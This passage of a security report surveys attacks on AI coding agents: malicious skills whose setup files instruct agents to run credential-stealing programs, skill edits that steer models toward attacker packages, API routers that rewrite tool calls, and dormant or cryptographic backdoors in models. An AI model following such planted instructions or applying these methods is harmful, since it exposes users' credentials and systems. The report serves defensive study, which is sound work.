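Two larger surveys found rates much closer to the lower one. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that its detection system flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and that manual review confirmed 400 of them. The security company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classified more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

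| Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ClawHub, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Seven registries (*MalSkills*) | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.27% |
| ESET's scans, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.33% |

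The rates in the first two rows each mainly reflect how active one attacker was. ClawHavoc accounts for most of the gap between them. Without that campaign, 6 of ClawHub's remaining 2,522 skills (0.24%) were malicious, which is not far from the rate Liu and colleagues found. Their rate would fall to 0.07% without its largest publisher.

Bhardwaj notes that ClawHub also required no review or signature for publishing, so an attacker could upload dozens of near-identical skills under slightly different names. In a marketplace of 2,857 skills, 335 uploads make up about 12% of the total, but they would make up only about 0.3% of 98,380.

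Researchers count copies and judge malice differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub, but counted copies republished under other names separately. There also wasn't time to review everything the software had flagged. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved harmfully in a short test. Koi's researcher validated each finding, but a skill counted as malicious if its documentation sent people to malware, even if its own code was harmless.

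The estimates also depend on when the skills were collected. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* shows that publication of new skills was flat until mid-January 2026 and then rose steeply, so the January collection missed most of the increase. The highest estimate covers the first few weeks of OpenClaw's marketplace. Unit 42 cites a finding by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the skills it analysed from that period were malicious.

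The number of malicious skills available to install can grow even as their share of all skills falls. Paubox reports that ESET's collection grew from 60,000 skills to nearly 900,000 between March and May 2026, while the malicious ones grew from about 600 to more than 3,000. Their share fell from about 1% to a third of that.

Many of the skills in these counts aren't trojans in the strict sense. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered from ClawHub, 607 relied on a fake prerequisite. These skills are closer to bait, since the harm comes from a separate program that the user or agent has to install. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found a covert payload behind a harmless cover story in 82 of 131 confirmed cases.

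These rates don't measure a particular user's chance of installing something malicious. Most skills in a registry may have hardly any users, and one malicious skill near the top of the rankings can do more harm than hundreds that nobody opens.

### Skills that became malicious after adoption

One family of malicious skills did get near the top. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose public code includes several skills. On 2 July 2026 the attacker set up a lookalike website address and GitHub organisation, then copied the whole project. By 5 July the copied skills were attracting installs on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the originals, so a check would have found nothing wrong.

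The attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip program on 6 July and a new setup document to the skills on 11 July. The document contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and settings for AI coding tools, and sent the attacker what it found.

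The attacker exploited the common practice of keeping prompts short by splitting a skill into several files, which the agent opens only when needed. The main Paperclip files described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup document, which the agent was to open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills also referred the agent to others in the family, so a skill with no harmful command could still lead it to that document.

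Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August by running them with a live agent in a sandbox and recording what happened. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The skills had been malicious for about three weeks. In the same month, the attacker put credential-stealing packages on PyPI under two names. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour.

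By then the family's install counters on skills.sh added up to more than 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of users. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual skills showed close to 300,000 each. Most installations probably included the whole family and added one to every counter, which would make the real number of installations about 300,000.

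Even that figure isn't a count of victims, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost credentials. One person or automated build can install a skill many times, and the figures may include installs by the attacker. Some installs came before 11 July, while the skills were still harmless. After that date, the payload ran only if the agent followed the setup document or someone installed or used the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

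The install counters show that a nine-day-old imitation skill could reach eighth place on a major registry's trending list. They may also have helped it get there, because users tend to take a high install count as a sign that others have found a skill safe.

Install counts are easy to mistake for victim counts. Zenity's August statement mentions a different malicious skill that collected more than 250,000 installs over several months, while its funding announcement describes the same skill as having reached 250,000 machines.

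### Steering an agent towards a chosen package

A malicious skill can deliver a payload without containing it, by recommending that the agent install a package the attacker controls. Coding agents constantly choose packages for their users, and skills often give legitimate advice of the same kind.

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependency steering. The attacker picks a package and edits a skill so that, for as many ordinary programming tasks as possible, a model that has loaded the skill imports the package, recommends it or lists it for installation in its answer. The researchers measure success by the average share of answers that include the package.

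Slopsquatting depends on luck, because the attacker has to wait for a model to invent a name they have registered. With steering, the attacker chooses the name in advance. The skill also stays loaded across sessions, so it can influence many decisions, whereas a hostile web page usually affects only the task in which the agent reads it.

The simplest method is to state in the skill that the agent should prefer a certain package. The researchers found that this works moderately well but is easy for a reviewer to notice, and then used an automated search to find less conspicuous edits that fitted the skill's apparent purpose. With these edits, several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, chose the package substantially more often. Edits developed on one model often worked on others.

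Those models are well behind the ones in current coding agents, which may be better at questioning an unfamiliar package. The experiments also tested only the model's answer, not whether an agent would install the package. In the setup experiments by Bagmar and Saraf, some combinations of model and harness stopped to inspect a suspicious package first, while others installed it.

Real attackers have been blunter so far. In the fake Paperclip skills, the attacker described their own copy of the software as the only supported version and warned agents not to use the genuine npm package. Zenity also investigated a skill that directed agents to an unverified Python package, and found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved and left empty, apparently for later use.

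Steering separates the recommendation from the malicious code. A reviewer of the skill sees only advice about packages, and the package registry has no record of the skill that sends agents to the package. The skill can no longer deliver the payload once the registry removes the package, and PyPI's defenders caught the Paperclip attacker's packages within hours. If the attacker first publishes an empty package, defenders have nothing to detect until the attacker adds the malicious code, and by then agents may already be recommending it.

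## Remote services that alter what the model sent

Investigators can examine the files that a malicious package or skill leaves behind, but a remote service runs on someone else's machine, so its users see only its replies. API routers are the most worrying of these services because they carry every message between an agent and its model, including the commands the agent is about to run.

### Where the encryption ends

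When an agent connects directly to a model provider, it checks the provider's certificate and the two agree on secret keys. Anyone on the network between them sees only encrypted data, and changing that data makes the connection fail.

Adding a router means changing one setting, the address where the agent sends its requests. The agent then checks the router's certificate and shares encryption keys with the router instead of the provider. The router's separate connection to the provider is also encrypted, but nothing guarantees that the reply the agent receives is the one the model produced.

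Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a project. The model answers with the command `run-tests`, and a malicious router replaces it with `placeholder-command`:

1. The agent encrypts the request and sends it to the router.
2. The router decrypts the request, encrypts it again and sends it to the provider.
3. The model returns a tool call containing `run-tests`, which the provider encrypts for the router.
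4. The router decrypts the reply, replaces `run-tests` with `placeholder-command` and encrypts the result for the agent.
5. The harness finds a valid call to a tool it knows and runs `placeholder-command`.

The model's safety training can't prevent the change, because the router makes it after the model has finished responding. Comparing the provider's records with the developer's would expose it, since the provider's show `run-tests`, which the model sent, and the developer's show `placeholder-command`, which arrived. But the provider account often belongs to the router's operator, so the developer can see only their own records.

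Many people accept this arrangement. OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, reports more than 10 million users and over 300 trillion tokens a month, according to figures cited in *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Rewriting the Response Path* examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own key or address.

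Resellers also sell access to models on a grey market, which *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* attributes partly to limits on who may use the models. Buyers may not get the model they paid for, and resellers may log customers' prompts and code.

### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested routers from the cheap end of this market. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

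In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) describes how the researchers opened an account on each router and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call it received, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

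| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers altered nothing during the first 50 requests. The other altered responses only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project and running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried either router briefly before adopting it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

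The study counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. It counted a router as using an AWS credential only if someone later used that credential.

### How far the sample reaches

Nine of 428 routers is about 2%, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study also excluded routers that companies run for their own staff. These results therefore don't provide a rate for OpenRouter, or for a service such as Amazon Bedrock, whose operator has a contract and a reputation to lose.

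The sample also can't show whether paid routers are safer. Even if the 28 paid routers had been chosen at random, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The study probably undercounts malicious routers in the market it covers. A finite test can miss other hidden conditions. A router that copies credentials without using them also looks the same as an honest one, so the 17 cases include only those in which someone used the bait credentials.

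*Rewriting the Response Path* argues that counting bad routers misses the main problem, since an honest router has the same power to alter commands and the agent couldn't tell if it started doing so. That is right about the design, but a developer choosing a router today still needs to know how often operators abuse that power. No comparable measurement exists for the large commercial routers.

### Leaked keys and decoy relays

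An honest router can expose its customers too, because routers often get their access from other routers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a request passes from a Taobao reseller to an aggregator, then to OpenRouter, and then to the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but every service along the way can read and change the traffic.

The researchers tested this with two kinds of bait. The first was one of their own OpenAI keys, which they leaked on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through the key, including more than seven Codex sessions. At least one session contained several other credentials. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated user or someone further along a chain had picked up the key.

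Researchers also set up deliberately insecure copies of popular router software on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to access them. Some intruders sent other users' requests through the decoys, which eventually handled about 2 billion tokens.

This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A malicious relay operator could have changed those commands without the users getting a chance to stop them. Users who had configured only the first router in the chain could not have known that their traffic passed through the decoys.

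The experiment shows that a router operator can put its customers at risk by accepting a cheap key or an open relay without checking where it came from. It doesn't show that any well-known router used the decoys.

### How coding agents handle altered replies

Liu and colleagues also built their own malicious router and connected it to four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. At least 99.6% of the altered tool calls reached the agents in a valid format, and none of the agents checked whether the reply had changed on the way. The test measured only delivery, so a permission prompt or sandbox might still have blocked the command.

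*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tracked malicious commands through to execution. Its test system, SIDEL, records an agent's normal work on a programming task, then replays the model's replies with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. Replaying the same replies makes it easier to attribute any difference to the insertion.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, adding faulty code, stealing private data and tampering with the project's software supply chain. They tried each call on three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. They also altered replies in four ways, from crude replacement to subtler changes. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level of subtlety.

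Stricter permission settings made no difference:

| Agent | Permission modes tested | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plan, accept edits, auto, bypass permissions | 0% in all four |
| Codex | Auto, Full Access | 0% in both |
| Cursor | Auto-review, Run Everything | 0% in both |
| OpenCode | Plan, Build | 0% in both |

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to prevent changes by instructing the model not to make any. A command that the router inserts never passes through the model, so the instruction has no effect on it. The automatic review modes ask a model to judge risky commands, but they send that request through the same router.

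The classifier that Claude Code now uses in place of step-by-step approval can therefore protect a user only if its verdict arrives unaltered. SIDEL also ran the agents on DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, so its 0% result doesn't fairly measure how well Anthropic's classifier judges commands over a direct connection.

The study did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action, so it can't show whether human approval would have helped. Anthropic's experiment with human testers gives little reason to think it would have.

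A user who judged the agent by its results might not notice the attack. With Claude Code, the task success rate fell by about 1 percentage point for the two DeepSeek models and about 7 for Kimi and Qwen. Three tasks are too few to put much weight on those differences. The 0% result is more convincing because it follows from how the agents work and held for every agent and model tested.

A router can also alter the code an agent writes. *Rewriting the Response Path* tested this by introducing security flaws into fixes for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The test used 12 issues where such a change was feasible and ran each with five models. The code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of the unaltered ones. About 52% of the altered fixes passed the project's public tests, compared with roughly 60% of the unaltered fixes. Those tests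 check whether the software works, so insecure code can pass them.

### Checks on the developer's machine

The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the provider, though this gives up the router's advantages and isn't possible everywhere. Running one's own router avoids relying on a third party's router but puts all the provider keys in one place. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of their choice.

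Developers who keep using a third-party router can put a policy gate in front of the agent's tools. The gate lets the agent download only from approved web addresses and install only approved packages. Liu and colleagues tested one on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious commands. It blocked all the malicious commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. But every malicious command got through when they simulated an attacker who knew the rules.

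SIDEL's version of the same idea blocked only 31–44% of malicious calls, probably because the test cases were different. Liu and colleagues used downloads and package installations, which are what a gate checks. Many of SIDEL's attacks wrote or edited files, and a faulty line of code has no web address or package name for the gate to look up.

The SIDEL researchers also had separate language models review each command before Claude Code ran it. They connected to these reviewers directly, so the router couldn't interfere.

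| Check before execution | Malicious calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approved addresses and packages | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The ranges cover the four ways of altering a reply. The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless. It isn't a false positive rate, because it doesn't count the harmless calls that the check allowed.

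Review clearly helped, but more than a third of the malicious calls still ran even in the best result. Review also requires a direct connection to a provider, and a developer who has one could use it for the agent's riskiest work instead of going through the router.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as a risky shell command. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89.0% of plain injections but only about half of those that swapped a package name or activated only under a certain condition. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the package swaps. *Rewriting the Response Path* also reports low detection rates for altered code, with the best detector catching 30% of cases on one benchmark and 9% on the other.

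An append-only log, which nobody can edit afterwards, records every request and reply along with the router's address, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log does not prevent attacks, but after an incident it can show which sessions used a bad router and which credentials passed through that router.

All these checks test whether a command looks dangerous, and none can establish where it came from. They are therefore unlikely to catch a router that replaces one reasonable-looking command with another.

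### Routers in attested hardware

Another approach is to stop the router's operator from reading or changing the traffic that passes through the router. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that does this with an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

The agent's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where a small program passes requests to the provider and replies back to the agent unchanged. The rest of the router, which handles accounts and billing, runs outside the enclave and receives only details such as the number of tokens. The enclave's program contains a fixed list of destinations, so the operator can't send the plaintext elsewhere.

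Attestation provides evidence that the enclave is running this program and not another. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A program on the developer's machine compares this fingerprint with that of source code the developer has checked, and sends nothing until the two match.

In tests, AEGIS blocked changed commands, swapped packages, conditional attacks and the theft of secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one. Both delays are small compared with a model call that takes a second or more.

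Someone still has to check that the source code does only what it is supposed to do. AEGIS keeps the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. Codex found eight of ten faults planted in a small test version, and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but AEGIS does not claim it proves that an audit would catch everything.

AEGIS also leaves the size and timing of messages visible to the operator. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can use these to reconstruct some of the text in a streamed reply. The design assumes that the hardware is secure, although researchers have broken other enclaves. People use routers partly to translate between providers' formats, which the program can't do because it passes messages on unchanged.

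The main advantage of attestation is that providers don't have to do anything. Router operators do have to adopt it, and dishonest ones won't, but customers can refuse to use routers that don't offer it.

### Replies signed by the provider

A provider could instead sign each reply with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key could detect a change. Deciding what to sign is difficult because honest routers often reorder the fields in a message or change its spacing, and either change would invalidate a signature on the exact bytes.

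*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a scheme called sign-c, which signs only what determines the agent's actions. Write *q* for the request and *c* for the tool calls in the reply, together with the reason the model stopped. The function *κ* puts each into a standard form, and *H* calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. With *s* for the session and *t* for the turn within it, the signed record is:

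- *b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))).

A small program beside the agent recalculates *b* from the request sent and the reply received. It passes the reply on only if the result matches the signed record and the signature is valid. In the earlier example, `run-tests` and `placeholder-command` have different hashes, so the program rejects the altered reply. The session and turn numbers stop a router from reusing an old signed reply.

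The program knows in advance which providers sign, so it also rejects a reply whose signature the router has removed. The router can still block replies, but the user would notice. This defense works only if the program gets the provider's public key through a channel the router doesn't control.

The researchers ran the signing step themselves, in front of ordinary model services. Sign-c rejected every altered reply and none of 694 clean ones, and added about 3 milliseconds to a median response time of 17.8 seconds. They tested it with reordered fields and changed spacing, but not with streamed replies that a router reassembles or replies converted between providers' formats. Routers routinely do both, so Sign-c may reject some clean replies in ordinary use.

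The signature in sign-c doesn't cover the model's prose, so a router could still change the explanation the developer reads. A signature also doesn't protect secrets, because the router has already seen them by the time the provider signs anything. To protect them, sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides the message but not the model name and other details the router needs.

Some routers also add instructions to a request or choose the model themselves, and a signed reply alone can't show whether they did so fairly. Yao and colleagues combine signatures with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a router prove that it followed approved rules without revealing its private data. This adds about 4.1 seconds per turn when the router chooses a model each time, and 0.11 seconds when it keeps one model for the whole conversation. An independent auditor must first approve the rules, and the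 providers must still sign their replies.

### Whether any provider signs its replies

No major provider appears to sign tool calls, and Liu and colleagues knew of none that did in April 2026. According to *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, an article by the security vendor Airia, OpenAI signs nothing in its replies, while Anthropic signs the model's extended reasoning but not its text or the tool calls that an agent executes. Flores's draft internet standard, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (August 2026), still described replies as arriving with no way to establish which model produced them.

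At least one small provider, EigenLabs, signs its replies. Its *Verify Signature* documents a signature on every reply from the EigenAI service, covering the model's name, the prompt and the output. The signature proves that the holder of EigenLabs' key vouched for the reply. The company also presents it as proof of which model ran, but the customer still has to trust EigenLabs about that. The signature would be enough to expose a router that changed a command.

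Signing adds little technical burden, so incentives are more likely to be the obstacle. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit users, routers and providers, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. At present, the provider would do the work of signing, but much of the benefit would go to people who reach its models through an intermediary.

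## How a trojan stays dormant and why testing misses it

Liu and colleagues studied API routers and found two that tampered with replies only under certain conditions. Attackers and researchers have built similar conditions into packages, models, templates and skills. A test catches such a trojan only if it happens to meet the condition.

### What has to change

Triggers differ in what has to change before the payload runs.

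| What has to change | Example | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| The date | The models in *SilentCall* steal credentials once the system message gives a certain year | A different date |
| The input | A poisoned chat template adds hidden instructions when the user types a certain phrase | The right phrase |
| The environment | One router altered commands only in Rust or Go projects where the agent ran them without approval | The same kind of project and settings |
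| The number of uses | Another router altered nothing during the first 50 requests | A longer run |
| The component itself | The email tool postmark-mcp began copying messages in its sixteenth version | A new test after every update |

A component can also start behaving differently when a server it contacts changes, even if its own files stay the same. The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion took commands from the attackers' servers, so inspecting the installed files could not have revealed everything it would eventually do. Attackers can also combine triggers. The Orion backdoor waited about two weeks and then checked what kind of machine it was on.

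An update differs from the other triggers because there is no malicious code to find before the update arrives. Phylum's *Dormant PyPI Package Updated to Deploy NovaSentinel Stealer* describes django-log-tracker, a package that first appeared in April 2022 and received a malicious update in February 2024. Its public source code hadn't changed in the meantime. Phylum thought someone had probably compromised the package rather than planned the attack for two years. An attacker can therefore get a long, harmless history by taking over an established package.

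### Packages that unlock in a developer's environment

Attackers have used environmental triggers in packages for years. *Malicious PyPI packages targeting highly specific MacOS machines* (Datadog Security Labs, 2024) describes one example. In a campaign that the security company Island disclosed in December 2026, the trigger is the presence of another Python package.

The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that a campaign Island calls DevGating began on 25 September and has used eight packages in four waves. The malicious code checks whether the running Python program has already loaded a particular part of requests, a popular library for fetching data from the web. If it has, the code derives a key from that part's name and decrypts the payload. Otherwise the payload stays encrypted.

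Programs that exchange data with websites routinely load the requests library. A scanner that tests the malicious package alone doesn't load requests, so the trojan stays dormant and the scan finds only a small tool that works as described.

In the most recent wave, the attacker also split the trojan between two packages from different PyPI accounts. One, mailreader, contains a working mail parser and a pickle file disguised as a configuration file. The other, confext, contains the code that loads the pickle file. A scanner that examines either package alone misses the connection, and if PyPI removes only one, the attacker can pair the other with a new package.

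Once the environment unlocks it, the payload adds a startup file that runs whenever Python starts, even if the user has uninstalled the package. It then fetches more code from an online page that the attacker can rewrite at any time, so the attacker can decide later what the trojan does.

If the code merely checked for requests before running, a reviewer could read the payload. Because the payload is encrypted, the reviewer also needs the key. But the key comes from a name that anyone can look up in a popular library, so an analyst who suspects the package can decrypt the payload without much trouble.

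An attacker can choose a less obvious key. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes a trojan in a maths library where a particular matrix unlocks encrypted code containing a remote-access program. A matrix is much harder to guess than the name of a widely used Python library.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a trigger appears with probability *p* in each test and the tests are independent. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all miss it with probability:

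- (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the trigger appears in one test in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, if each test has a probability *p* of containing the trigger, the number of tests required is the *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. A trigger that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

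A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. If a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the tool contains this trojan, a thousand clean tests should lower that estimate only to about 0.91%.

Users run far more trials than testers do. If agents call the tool a million times a day, the same trigger will appear about 100 times a day.

The calculation also overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes that a tester who activates the trigger always notices the payload. If a tester notices it only with probability *d*, the chance of missing it in every test rises to (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Some tool trojans return correct answers while stealing data. For a tester who checks only the answers, *d* is zero, so running more tests won't reveal the trojan.

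*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same difficulty for AI models that behave unsafely on only a tiny share of test inputs. It concludes that where testing from outside is statistically inadequate, assurance about worst-case behaviour requires other safeguards, such as examining the model's internals or monitoring it in use.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of containing the trigger. For many real triggers, that chance is zero under some conditions and close to one under others, and repeating a test under conditions where it is zero will never activate the trojan.

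With a date trigger, *p* is zero until the date arrives or someone changes the clock. If a backdoor fired only on its trigger, a tester could send the model a million requests with last year's date and see nothing. But most of the poisoned models in *SilentCall* also made the malicious call on 0.2–0.6% of requests without the trigger, so a few thousand requests would probably have exposed them to a tester who checked the tool calls. A single request with the trigger year in the system message would almost certainly have been enough. Trying several dozen years takes minutes, so a year trigger is one of the easier triggers to find if a tester thinks to look for it.

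Triggers that count uses break the assumption in a different way, because the tests are no longer independent. According to Risky Bulletin, delays in routers are meant to hide later commands behind a history of clean operation. Crosley describes a router that waits for 50 requests. If it kept a separate count for each account, it would have passed a thousand trials of 50 requests, each on a new account, but one longer trial might have caught it.

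Testers can vary the environment too, but just ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a program has loaded requests or whether an agent needs approval for commands, make 1,024 combinations. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) shows that a model can also learn to act only when tools are available, so tests in plain chat miss the behaviour.

Tests of one version of a component don't cover later updates to it. Pinning an exact version solves this for many packages, because the code that runs is then the code someone tested. Pinning doesn't help with a router, whose operator can change the software behind the same address, or with a package that downloads more code after installation.

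### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester could overcome all of these problems by guessing the right conditions, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proved that an attacker can use triggers that nobody else could feasibly guess.

In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this as a service to people with bad credit.

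One of the paper's constructions uses digital signatures and works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce one. The attacker adds a signature check to the model and treats part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature *σ*. If *h* is the original model and *h′* the altered one, the rule is:

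- if *σ* is a valid signature of *m*, *h′* gives the answer the attacker wants;
- otherwise, *h′* gives the same answer as *h*.

Random tests have practically no chance of containing a valid signature. The proof also shows that without the secret key, no efficient method can find any input on which the two models differ, even if the tester has a complete copy of the altered model. "Efficient" here means that the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

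This backdoor hides its triggers, but its signature check is not disguised, so someone who examines the model's structure may recognise it.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker trains the network normally but generates those random weights with a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input then reverses the model's decision.

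Distinguishing the patterned numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for a second simple network, under a different assumption.

The better-hidden backdoor is easier for outsiders to exploit. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the secret, then use the backdoor on any other input. With the backdoor that relies on signed inputs, seeing examples doesn't let an observer produce new ones.

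The paper also shows how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A signature backdoor can therefore survive a buyer's attempts to train it away. But a buyer who wanted to teach the model something new would probably notice, because ordinary training would have no effect.

### What the proofs do not cover

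These results concern classifiers, and the strongest concerns networks much simpler than a language model. The paper describes its method of planting a pattern in a network's starting weights as a proof of concept, and developers normally train every layer, which could disturb the pattern. Language models aren't necessarily safe, however. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a 2024 construction that writes cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

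The proofs also apply only to finding a backdoor before it is triggered. Someone can still observe the payload when it runs, for example by monitoring the machine and network an agent uses to upload a password.

Kaneko's own result limits what an attacker can do with poisoned training data. Suppose the attacker influences training only by labelling examples as triggers or non-triggers according to a secret rule. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned that rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training will also fail.

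Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When a harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

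The defender needs examples of the trigger, but there may not be any before the first attack. Kaneko tried generating them by searching a backdoored model for likely trigger words. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two words or phrases, but usually failed when ten had to appear together. The search also used the payload's exact output, which a real defender often won't know.

Anyone who publishes a finished model can change both its training data and its weights, so Kaneko's result is most useful to developers who train their own models on other people's data. It offers little protection to those who download a stranger's model.

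### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests one defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, so a tiny change to the input has little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change, and the user can add only so much noise before the model becomes useless.

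In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid running the model on the suspicious input and instead work out the answer from its outputs on random inputs. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Suppose the correct answers lie on a straight line, and a user wants the answer for an input of 5. The model gives 31 for an input of 10 and 61 for an input of 20. The line through those points gives 16 for an input of 5, even if the attacker has made the model output something else for that input. The model might also give wrong answers for a few random inputs, so the user repeats the calculation with other pairs of inputs and takes the median.

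The actual method chooses pairs of points in many dimensions so that each point, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all such inputs can't give bad answers at many of the chosen points. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But small errors grow, so in the basic version the model's ordinary answers have to be much more accurate than the final answer the user wants.

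The guarantee depends on the problem the model is solving. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for cases where the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proof also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed, but it requires no security assumption about the model. The user can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of examples.

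They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Nobody has a comparable formula for which shell command an agent should run next, so the method can't yet remove a trojan from a coding agent.

### What waiting costs the attacker

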